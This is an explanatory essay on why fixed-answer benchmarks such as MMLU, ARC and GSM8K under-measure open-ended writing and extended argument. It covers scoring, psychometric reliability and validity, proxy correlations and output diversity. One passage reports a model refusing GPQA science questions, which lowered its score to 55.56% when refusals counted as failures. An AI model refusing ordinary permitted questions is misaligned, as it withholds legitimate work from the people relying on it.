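# Why exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, ARC and GSM8K under-measure open-ended generation and long-range argumentation

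## What MMLU, ARC and GSM8K ask, and how they are scored

MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are benchmarks for language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring that researchers use to compare models. These three resemble school and professional exams, and every question has one stored correct answer, called the reference answer. In MMLU and ARC it is one of a few listed options, and in GSM8K it is a number. A test of this kind is a fixed-format test, and its reference answers make up the answer key.

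Much of what people want from a language model has no answer key. Writing a cover letter, a story or a meeting summary is open-ended generation, because the result can be good in many different ways. Proofs, legal opinions and essays are extended arguments, because their conclusions rest on many linked steps. The question is how far a score on short questions with stored answers supports a claim about a model's ability to produce either kind of text.

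### The three question sets

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the largest of the three benchmarks. Students collected its 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested linguistic skill or common sense, and models had matched people on several of them within about a year of release. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a broader test of the knowledge a model acquires during pretraining, when it learns from huge quantities of text.

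In one MMLU law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning salesmen off, drives up to a house, and an explosive charge buried in the driveway injures him. The test-taker must decide whether he can recover damages from the owner. Each option combines a yes or no with a legal ground, for example that he cannot because the sign warned him. If a law teacher set the same facts as an essay question, students would have to find the grounds themselves. MMLU lists the grounds in the options, one of which is right. The three wrong options are called distractors.

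Hendrycks and colleagues mention that some researchers already wanted evaluation to move towards text that models write themselves, but chose multiple choice because generated text is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric. This practical reason leaves open whether picking an option is a good stand-in for writing an answer.

ARC is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. It has nothing to do with ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles that often turns up in recent model announcements. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, gathered 7,787 multiple-choice questions that examiners had written for pupils of roughly 8 to 13. Their worry was that programs could do well on existing question sets by following surface cues, so they used two simple programs as a filter.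 One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that stated the question together with an option. The other picked the option whose words kept company with the question's words more often than chance would predict. Its measure, pointwise mutual information, is

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability that two expressions occur within ten words of each other, and p(x) · p(y) is what that probability would be if they were independent. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong form the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 form the Easy Set.

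A question about what a barometer measures went into ARC's Easy Set because many sentences on the web link barometers to air pressure. A typical Challenge question is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster, mass, weight and hardness. The answer is luster, but "mineral" and "hardness" often occur together, so word association favors hardness. Some systems tested at the time scored up to 61% on the Easy Set, but none did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge Set.

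OpenAI introduced GSM8K three years later in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Hired writers composed its 8,500 grade-school word problems from scratch, each with a worked solution in ordinary language. About 1,000 problems are used for testing and the rest for training. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. The stated aim was to diagnose why models failed at multi-step reasoning, where one error can make every later step wrong. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The worked solution is 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each, so the reference answer is 6.

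### From a response to a score

In the original MMLU procedure the model never writes an answer in any ordinary sense. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, then sets out the question with its options and ends with "Answer:". At that point the evaluators look up the probabilities of just four tokens, the letters A to D, and take the largest as the model's choice:

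choice = the letter in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(letter | prompt)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to A, 0.12 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.11 to D, and spreads the remaining 0.52 over tokens that are not option letters. C counts as its choice because it has the highest probability of the four letters. If C is the reference answer, the model earns the same full point as one that gave C 0.99. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model's choice matches the reference answer.

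Evaluators can also let the model respond in text and then extract the letter it chose. This suits current models, which often reason at length before they answer, but it requires a program to find the letter. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes such a set-up for ARC's Challenge Set, with one version that asks for a direct answer and another that lets the model reason first. Because the reasoning version produces long outputs, the evaluators apply both a strict and a flexible extraction rule. A strict rule usually accepts an answer only in a prescribed form, while a flexible one accepts anything in the text that looks like the answer. Neither rule gives credit for the reasoning, and a model that chooses correctly can still lose the point because of how it phrases its answer.

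GSM8K has no answer options, so the model writes out a solution and a program extracts the final number. Under this exact-match scoring, the response counts as right only if that number equals the reference answer. The working is not graded, so a wrong argument that happens to end in the right number gets full credit. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who created GSM8K, noticed this problem. Writing out the working still helps models reach the right number. When they trained a smaller version of GPT-3 to give the final answer straight away, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

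Exact-match scoring also depends on the answer key being correct. In one of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Half of the people have three sodas each, two have four and one has five, for a total of 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, which leaves 14 of the 36. The printed solution adds a stray 3, gets 25, and gives the final answer as 11, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them. Errors at that rate matter a good deal when the best models are a point or two apart near the top, though they hardly matter for a model that scores 50%.

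GSM8K has a different limit from the two multiple-choice tests. The model has to write several sentences of working and produce a number it has not been shown, but the working is not scored, and every problem has a single number as its answer. MMLU and ARC only require the model to choose among given answers, though school science questions don't have to be asked this way. *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?* (2021) presented ARC-DA, a version of ARC in which the system has to give the answer itself. Its test set contains 1,397 of the original questions.

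### What a score can support

The study of human examinations has four terms that also apply to benchmarks. The construct is the ability the examiners want to measure. In the written theory test for a driving licence, the construct is safe driving, and the score is the number of correct answers about road signs and stopping distances. Reliability is how far the score would stay the same with other questions, another grader or a repeat of the test. Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the score.

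A driving theory test can be very reliable, and it is decent evidence that a candidate knows the road signs, but it is poor evidence that the candidate can drive because it doesn't test steering or braking. This fault is called construct under-representation, which means the test fails to sample part of the ability it supposedly measures. More questions about road signs would make the score more reliable but still wouldn't test steering. The same score is valid evidence for one conclusion and weak evidence for another, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what for.

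MMLU has at least 100 test questions in every subject, more than most examinations for people, which helps its reliability. But Hendrycks and colleagues write that legal understanding involves both applying rules to complicated facts and giving answers with stipulations and explanations. The question about the salesman tests the application of rules, but no MMLU question requires the model to explain anything. A high law score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can recognise the correct legal outcome, but further evidence is needed to conclude that it can draft the opinion.

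"Under-measure" can mean two things, one of which is that the score comes out too low. An example is a result on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of Anthropic's model, reports two scores from the testing firm Vals AI. The score was 93.18% when another Anthropic model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The lower score reflects Fable 5's safeguards at least as much as its grasp of science.

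"Under-measure" can also mean that a test leaves a skill out, which is the complaint against MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Such a test can still produce scores that are too high. With four options, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a model that knows 60% of the answers scores 70%. The score can rise further if patterns in the options give away the right answer without the question, which is called a choices-only shortcut. A score of 70% may therefore overstate what a model knows while giving no information about how well it writes.

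### Where the tests stand in late 2026

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU was far from saturated in 2020, when the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% and people without special training, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human candidates where exam statistics were available and educated guesses elsewhere. They expected MMLU to be an "enduring and informative goalpost". In December 2023, Google announced that its Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on it.

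It is harder to say when models saturated ARC and GSM8K. Cobbe and colleagues did not expect it to happen soon for GSM8K. They extrapolated from GPT-3, which they admitted was naive, and calculated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to reach 80% with ordinary training on GSM8K problems. That is more than 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3. The clearest sign that models have since saturated both tests is that the leading developers have stopped quoting them.

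OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for GPT-6 Astra compares up to six models on dozens of tests. It omits MMLU, the school-science ARC, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. It does include ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles unrelated to the school-science ARC. It also includes GPQA Diamond, but the scores barely distinguish the models. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, and the other five score between 92.6% and 95.3%. In the same table, scores on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research workflows, range from 21.4% to 64.6%.

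The November launches look much the same. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI cited multistep professional work, scientific workflows, coding and legal assignments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a table of fourteen tests. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, and Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, discuss the rows on coding, business workflows, freelance jobs, simulated robotics, cybersecurity and protein design, none of which is an exam-style test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the table's highest score on business workflows, 53.9%. Because the table is Anthropic's, it doesn't show which tests Google itself still reports for Gemini 4.

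Exam-style questions are still used to test the strongest models. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra on factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond, a test of reasoning and knowledge (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The older tests remain in common use for smaller models. A May 2026 comparison of EngGPT2, an Italian model, with other open models used ARC's Challenge Set, GSM8K and MMLU, presumably because smaller models still differ on them.

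Saturation is a separate fault from construct under-representation, and a benchmark in any format can saturate. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which has no answer options and requires a model to find its way through unfamiliar environments. A much harder MMLU would separate the best models again, but it still wouldn't require them to write anything.

### Four positions

Defenders of exam scores argue that they are a good enough proxy because models that do well on exams also tend to do well on freer tasks. Critics object that fixed-answer tests don't score writing, judgment or variety, which they consider the skills that matter. A compromise, associated with the science tests SciBench and SciEval, is to have the model write a free answer and check it against a key. The most demanding view is that only grading whole pieces of work, such as a complete proof or a finished legal memo,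 is enough.

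## The case that exam scores are a good enough proxy

A test can predict a skill without resembling it. Climate researchers use the width of tree rings to estimate rainfall in past centuries, because ring widths and rain-gauge readings rise and fall together in the years that have both. Defenders of exam scores make a similar argument about language models. Picking an option is different from drafting a legal opinion, but if the models that pick well also draft well, they argue, the exam is a good enough proxy and is easier to run.

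The evidence consists of correlations between scores on different tests. A correlation of 1 means a test-taker's score on one test determines their score on the other, 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second, and a negative value means high scorers on one tend to do badly on the other. Education researchers were collecting these figures on people long before language models existed.

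### Multiple choice and essays in human exams

Some of the most striking figures come from the Advanced Placement exams, college-level papers that American high-school students take. Each has a multiple-choice section and a free-response section. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analyzed the chemistry and United States history papers and found that the free-response sections yielded little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections had already provided. "Information" has an exact meaning here. If θ is a candidate's ability and SE(θ) is the standard error (roughly, the typical size of the mistake) with which a test estimates it, then

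I(θ) = 1 / SE(θ)²

so a test that halves the error gives four times the information. Among 18,462 chemistry candidates, multiple choice gave between 8 and 19 times as much information per minute as free response did, according to the summary by Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*. The main reason is sampling. While one candidate writes an essay on a single topic, another can answer many short questions on many topics, and a lucky or unlucky topic matters much less.

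Candidates could also choose which of the free-response questions to answer. Lukhele and colleagues found that scoring people on their choice of questions, without reading the answers, gave almost as much information as grading the answers. This is an unusually clear case of a measure that predicts a skill without resembling it. It also shows how such measures fail, because if candidates learned that their choices counted, the weak ones would copy the choices of the strong ones, and the choices would no longer predict skill.

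The 8-to-19 range rests on an assumption that favors multiple choice. The statistical model gives each candidate a single ability, so if essays also draw on a separate skill, the model treats that skill's effect as random error. In *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) tested this assumption on the computer science and chemistry exams. They used factor analysis, a method for finding the smallest number of underlying abilities that would explain a table of scores. The free-response sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections.

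Rodriguez pooled many such comparisons in a 2003 meta-analysis. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place*, gives its mean correlations as 0.92 over 21 studies in which both formats used the same question wording, and 0.85 over 35 studies in which the wording differed. Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, quote a lower overall figure of 0.67 from Rodriguez and find the same value in their own analysis of 34 studies. Both of these figures are uncorrected for random error in the two tests, while the higher ones probably are corrected.

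That average of 0.67 combines very different results for different kinds of writing. Breuer and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.80 with short written answers but only 0.46 with essays, though the essay figure rests on just 16 results. The correlation also differed by subject, at 0.85 for quantitative knowledge and 0.64 for reading and writing. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) had reported a similar difference between subjects among 199 eighth-graders, who took mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension questions in three formats each. Format made no difference to what the mathematics questions measured, but it had some effect on what the verbal comprehension questions measured.

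A later study of American high-school tests by Lissitz and colleagues, which Hift also reviews, is a bigger problem for the defenders. The correlation between formats was 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in US government and 0.74 in English. These correlations are between the underlying factors, which exclude random error, so poor grading can't explain the drop. Short questions look like an excellent stand-in for written answers in algebra but a mediocre one in English, which is closer to writing and argument.

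Correlations measure how people do relative to one another, not how well anyone does. In the studies that Breuer and colleagues pooled, people scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on multiple choice than on open questions, and the size of this gap was practically unrelated to the strength of the correlation (−0.03). So even the defenders of exam scores claim only that a model that scores 90% on MMLU probably writes better legal opinions than one that scores 60%, not that its opinions deserve 90%.

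The most important evidence should come from comparing each format with an outcome people care about, and multiple choice does surprisingly well in such comparisons. Schult and Sparfeldt took two international tests of fourth-graders, one in reading and one in mathematics, and compared both formats with the school grades of several thousand German pupils. All the correlations were close to 0.5, and the formats differed by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. In the pooled studies of Breuer and colleagues, multiple-choice scores tracked school performance better than open answers did (0.38 against 0.27). However, school grades are partly based on exam results, so this is weaker support than a comparison with performance at work would be.

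Hift draws the boldest conclusion, that medical schools should consider phasing out open-ended questions in final examinations. He uses an example to argue that multiple choice can test more than recall. A wasted 24-year-old woman has nosebleeds, swollen lymph nodes, mild thrush in the mouth, small purple spots on the skin and a very low platelet count. The candidate must choose the most urgent of five treatments, each of which would be sensible for some similar patient. This requires the candidate to infer a likely HIV infection, recognize an immune disorder that destroys platelets, rule out a severe bacterial infection and then decide what can't wait. On this view, the difficulty lies in the case description, and the answer format hardly matters. The argument is persuasive for diagnosis, which ends in a decision, but less so for an essay, where much of the work is setting out the reasons.

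### When the precise proxy beats the direct test

Some defenders go further and argue that an indirect test can measure a skill better than a test that samples it directly. Wainer and Thissen, whom Hift quotes, describe a choice between measuring nearly the right thing accurately and exactly the right thing badly.

The first ingredient is sampling error. If a model would get a proportion p of all questions of some kind right, and it answers n of them, the standard error of its score is

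SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

MMLU has about 14,000 test questions. For a model that scores 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,000) = 0.0025, or 0.25 percentage points. Suppose experts grade ten long proofs as acceptable or not, and the model has a 65% chance of passing each one. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 10) = 0.15, or 15 points. A 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 89.5% to 90.5% in the first case and from roughly 35% to 95% in the second. Cutting the error on the proofs to 3 points would take about 250 of them, and matching MMLU's precision would take about 35,000.

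Real results are similar. *D-GEN* (Byun and Choi, 2025) reports an MMLU score of 79.78% for Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, with a standard error of 0.32 points, where the formula gives 0.34. Partial credit would shrink the error on the proofs somewhat, since a grade out of seven carries more information than a pass or fail. However, a small standard error is evidence that a score is reliable, not that it is valid.

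The second ingredient is a formula from the early days of mental testing. Random error in either of two tests makes their scores agree less than the underlying abilities do, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √( reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2 )

Reliability runs from 0, for a score that is pure noise, to 1, for a score with no random error. If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.9, and an exam of reliability 0.9 measures one while graded essays of reliability 0.7 measure the other, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.71. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from noisy grading and too few essays, though a critic might take it as evidence that the exam misses a good part of what the essays measure. Defenders of exam scores can make the same argument about the correlation of 0.51 between final answers and proofs on IMProofBench,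 a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Measurement error can explain only part of the 0.46 correlation that Breuer and colleagues found between essay and multiple-choice scores. If the true correlation were 0.9 and the multiple-choice tests had a reliability of 0.9, the essays would need a reliability of about 0.29 to produce that result. That would be very low even for essays, so they probably do measure something the multiple-choice tests don't.

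The same formula gives a rule for choosing between the two tests. A direct test correlates with the ability it samples at the square root of its own reliability. An indirect test correlates with that ability at the true correlation times the square root of *its* reliability. Squaring both shows that the indirect test is the better guide whenever

(true correlation)² × reliability of the indirect test > reliability of the direct test

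With the correlation of 0.94 for algebra and biology and a multiple-choice reliability of 0.9, the left side is 0.80. Written answers in those subjects are the better guide only if their reliability is above 0.80, which is a demanding standard. With the correlation of 0.74 for English, the left side falls to 0.49, and moderately careful grading of several essays should be more reliable than that. The argument for a precise proxy is therefore sound where the two abilities nearly coincide, but it weakens quickly as they diverge because the correlation is squared.

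### From people to models

All of this concerns people, and a language model could in principle do well on exams but write very badly. Several experiments have therefore compared test formats directly on models.

In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (2024), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test. They ran 60 open models on the original problems and used the models' wrong answers as distractors. They scored the new version by the probabilities of the option letters, as in MMLU, so the models wrote no working. Across ten sets of questions with different distractors and option orders, scores on the two versions still correlated at 0.86 on average, and a given model's score varied by only about one point. Testing one 32-billion-parameter model took 13 minutes instead of 7 hours.

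When Zhang and colleagues used random numbers near the right answer as distractors, instead of the models' own mistakes, the correlation fell to 0.71. A multiple-choice test seems to track free answers best when its wrong options are errors that test-takers actually make, and collecting those errors takes some effort.

The same researchers also adapted two sets of programming problems that originally asked for a program. Listing whole programs as options would have made the questions very long and unnatural, so they asked what a given program would output instead. They say that this tests a different ability and that the scores aren't comparable. They also limit their method to questions with short, unique answers, which excludes translation and summarizing. The conversion worked for grade-school arithmetic, where the answer was already a single number. But the experiment had no multiple-choice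 version of writing a program, its closest task to extended writing, to validate.

*D-GEN* reports a more impressive figure, but it supports a narrower claim. Byun and Choi trained a model to write distractors (wrong options) so that researchers can turn open questions into multiple choice. To check the distractors, they replaced the wrong options throughout MMLU and tested 21 models on both versions, each with and without solved examples in the prompt, which gave 42 results to rank. Although scores fell by 5 points on average, the rank correlation between the versions was 0.99. Kendall's tau was 0.94, which means that about 97% of all pairs of results came out in the same order. The experiment shows that MMLU's ranking doesn't depend on its particular wrong options. Because both versions were multiple choice, it doesn't show whether a free-answer version would rank the models the same way.

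More broadly, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it follows. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics scores predict coding scores almost as well as they predict other mathematics scores, then perhaps they predict essay quality too.

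Factor analyses and related methods find one dominant dimension in test scores, but they differ on how much of the variation it explains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half for a wider and more varied collection of tests. The share seems to shrink as the tests become more varied, as one would expect. The number of factors is also disputed. The *ADELE technical blog* lists analyses that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement mainly to changing sets of models and to test batteries that cover too little.

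None of the five tests behind the 90% figure grades an essay or a proof, and this is the most important gap for the proxy argument. Four have stored answers, and the fifth, HumanEval, runs the model's code to see whether it works. A factor common to all five might well extend to essays, but the analysis can't show that it does.

Human votes come closer to testing that. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type any request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *MixEval* (2024) describes a test that selects existing benchmark questions with stored answers to match what users ask. Its harder version correlated with the Arena's overall ratings slightly better than the Arena's own English-only ratings did. Mixtures drawn from the same benchmarks without this matching did worse. This is probably the defenders' best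 single result, because people vote on free text and the gain came from choosing better topics while the answers stayed fixed.

*LiveBench* (2024), another test scored against stored answers, matches the Arena less closely. The overall trend is similar, but some models, including Google's Gemini 1.5, did noticeably better with Arena voters. *LiveBench* suggests that people may have liked the style of these models' replies. If so, the mismatch is partly due to flaws in votes as a measure of quality. In any case, voting on a chat reply is quite different from an expert grading a legal opinion.

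### Models of similar strength

The main objection is that these correlations come from comparing models of very different ability. In a primary school, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among ten-year-olds alone, the correlation nearly vanishes. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Many collections of models resemble the whole school, with small old models that fail at everything and large new ones that do well at everything. Epoch AI notes that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

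The effect is easy to calculate if the relation between two tests is a straight line with even scatter around it. Let r be the correlation in the full group and u the spread of first-test scores in the narrower group, as a fraction of the spread in the full group. The correlation within the narrower group is then

r × u / √( 1 − r² + r²u² )

If r is 0.9 and the narrower group has a quarter of the spread, the correlation falls to 0.46, even though the tests are the same. It falls because the narrower group lacks the large differences that showed up on both tests.

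Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects the number of parameters a model has. In Kearns's analysis of results from a public leaderboard of open models, this factor disappeared once the statistical model accounted for size separately. The remaining abilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that didn't separate out size.

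*BenchScope* (2026) reports an even starker case with MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries). Across a wide range of model sizes, scores on the two tests have a correlation of about +0.5. Among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation is about −0.68, so models in that range that do better on MATH tend to do worse on MuSR.

Defenders can fairly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that similar models are hard to rank on any test, including a second version of the same one. Suppose two models would score 90.0% and 90.2% on an endless supply of MMLU questions. With 14,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.36 points if the errors are independent. Two equally good versions of MMLU would then rank the pair in opposite orders about four times in ten. *STRABLE* (2026), which concerns machine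 learning on tables of data, proves more generally that as two benchmarks grow, their remaining disagreement depends on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) compared small selections of questions with the full benchmarks they came from and found that agreement was lower where the models were closer. Since two versions of the same exam can disagree on such pairs, critics shouldn't blame multiple choice when it ranks them differently from essays.

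Small samples make these correlations uncertain. With 15 models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, according to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which also repeats advice to use at least ten models. Some of the correlations in these studies rest on as few as five. The same problem affects the low correlations that seem to count against exam scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, but with so few models that could easily be chance, so it doesn't prove that coding and knowledge are unrelated.

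Noise can't fully explain the correlation of −0.68, though, because random error pulls correlations towards zero. Across all 188 models in the *BenchScope* analysis, the correlation was −0.64, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to −0.54, so chance is an unlikely explanation there. The models in that set do differ in what they are good at, perhaps because some developers trained hard for mathematics at the expense of other skills.

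Probably the deepest disagreement about the proxy is over why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark tables. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who raises it improves everything, essays included. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. The second-largest pattern in Epoch's data is a little evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models stand out on it because they are relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what Anthropic is known to have worked on.

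If the link between exam scores and good writing is deep, scores will go on predicting good writing whatever developers do. If it is contingent, scores predict good writing only while developers happen to put effort into both, and a laboratory that trained for exams alone would break the link, much as chemistry candidates could by copying each other's choice of questions. Evidence from people can't settle which is true of models, because pupils who take multiple-choice exams have usually also spent years writing essays, and no school can train one skill as separately as a developer can.

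How much this matters depends on the decision. *BenchScope* gives the example of moving from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. The positive correlation applies there because larger models generally do better on both tests, so either score will usually identify the better model. The correlation is less helpful for choosing between two leading models. In November 2026, Epoch AI found a 17-point gap on tasks from its own work between two models that roughly tie on its benchmark index.

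## The case that fixed answers leave out writing, judgment and variety

Critics of exam scores think that picking an answer and writing one are separate skills, and that a test of picking leaves out most of what people want from a language model. Defenders treat the two as signs of much the same ability. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) makes the critics' case in detail. It is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other people's experiments and from research on school exams.

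A model that picks from four options is doing what Balepur and colleagues call validation, which means judging answers supplied by others. Validation is useful for grading homework or ranking search results, but writing an email or a program requires generation. Balepur and colleagues cite experiments in which the answers models wrote were inconsistent with how the same models judged answers. If a model's ability to validate can differ from its ability to generate, a validation score is weak evidence about generation.

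A single stored answer is also a problem when a question has several defensible ones. In one common-sense question, Ash retakes a failed test and does well, and the model must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The reference answer is "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible. Any of the three could be right, depending on Ash. In the study behind this example, people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time, and a model that chooses the same distractor is marked wrong.

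### What people ask models to do

Balepur and colleagues report that multiple choice makes up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford University, and 71% of those in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Using a study of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, they estimated that at most 7.2% of requests called for validation, with 4.3% asking for an evaluation and 2.9% for a comparison.

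Two teams have since sorted requests from WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, and their results look contradictory. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 26,070 open-ended queries, which have many possible good answers, and 8,817 closed ones, so about three in four were open-ended. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) states that the vast majority of WildChat prompts do not allow several valid answers.

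Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Zhang and colleagues excluded requests for code and requests to rewrite user-supplied text. Jiang and colleagues kept only English queries of 15 to 200 characters, which removes most requests with a pasted document. Rewriting a paragraph still requires the model to write, even if only a few results would be good. The critics' claim that most requests call for generation therefore seems safe, but their stronger claim that most requests have many good answers depends on how such requests are defined. These conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before people gave models day-long tasks, so use has presumably moved further from exam questions.

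The mismatch doesn't refute the proxy argument, because a proxy doesn't have to resemble what it measures. Tree rings, for example, can be used to estimate past rainfall. The mismatch matters most when someone averages a whole suite of tests and treats the result as a measure of overall usefulness, because validation then gets far more weight than users' requests would justify. The 71% figure also dates from 2023, and the leading developers' launch pages now include few exam-style tests.

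Critics object to more than multiple choice, since GSM8K has no answer options but is still scored only on the final number. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Multiple choice appeared in 40.0% of them, while 81.3% used exact match at least in part and 40.7% used it alone, so at least four in ten used exact match without any multiple-choice questions. Only 17.1% used a language model as a judge, 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than 10% set complete real-world tasks.

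Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so these percentages are approximate, but the gap between 81% and 17% is too wide for that to matter much. However, exact match is a good way to grade arithmetic, and the survey measured only how common it is, so it can't show how often it is the wrong choice.

### Bloom's taxonomy and the level "create"

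Bloom's taxonomy, a standard way for teachers to describe what a question demands, has six levels, which are remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. With the barometer from ARC's Easy Set, for example, a pupil *remembers* that it measures air pressure, *understands* why the reading falls before a storm, and *applies* this to forecast tomorrow's weather. Working out whether a low reading comes from the weather or the altitude is *analyzing*, judging which of two barometers would suit a ship is *evaluating*, and designing a barometer is *creating*. SciEval uses the same taxonomy to organize its science questions.

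Balepur and colleagues say only that multiple-choice questions for the higher levels are hard to write. Hift's question about the woman with nosebleeds suggests that good examiners can write them, since the candidate has to analyze the case and weigh five reasonable treatments. But multiple-choice questions can't test "Create", because someone else has already written the options and the test-taker can only evaluate them.

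One example of the difficulty is *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), which was meant to test whether models could interpret microscopy images, come up with hypotheses and propose experiments. Twelve biologists wrote 1,042 questions with detailed answers, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. To make scoring practical, the team then turned them into multiple choice, which cut the average answer to less than a third of its length. In the first version, GPT-4o scored 93% without seeing the images, because it could rule out many of the wrong options from general knowledge of biology. The team rewrote the questions to remove such clues.

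Burgess and colleagues used a model trained to estimate Bloom levels, which placed their finished questions mainly at levels three and four, apply and analyze. That is higher than most comparable tests of research-level science, but two of the three tasks originally involved creating something. A model that does well on the finished questions can recognize a sensible experiment but may not be able to think of one.

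### Variety across responses

Some qualities, such as variety, show up only when a model answers the same request many times. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o to name one winner of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics. In the five replies they print, GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times and Terence Tao once. Eight people at the researchers' institution gave seven different names. All of these answers are correct, so a test that marks one reply at a time would give them all full credit.

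NoveltyBench tests how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. It uses 1,100 prompts that should draw varied answers from people, and it sampled ten replies per prompt from each of 20 models. Two replies count as distinct if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names doesn't count. A small classifier that matched human labels 79% of the time sorted the replies by this standard. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct replies out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model, averaged 6.74, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 3.20.

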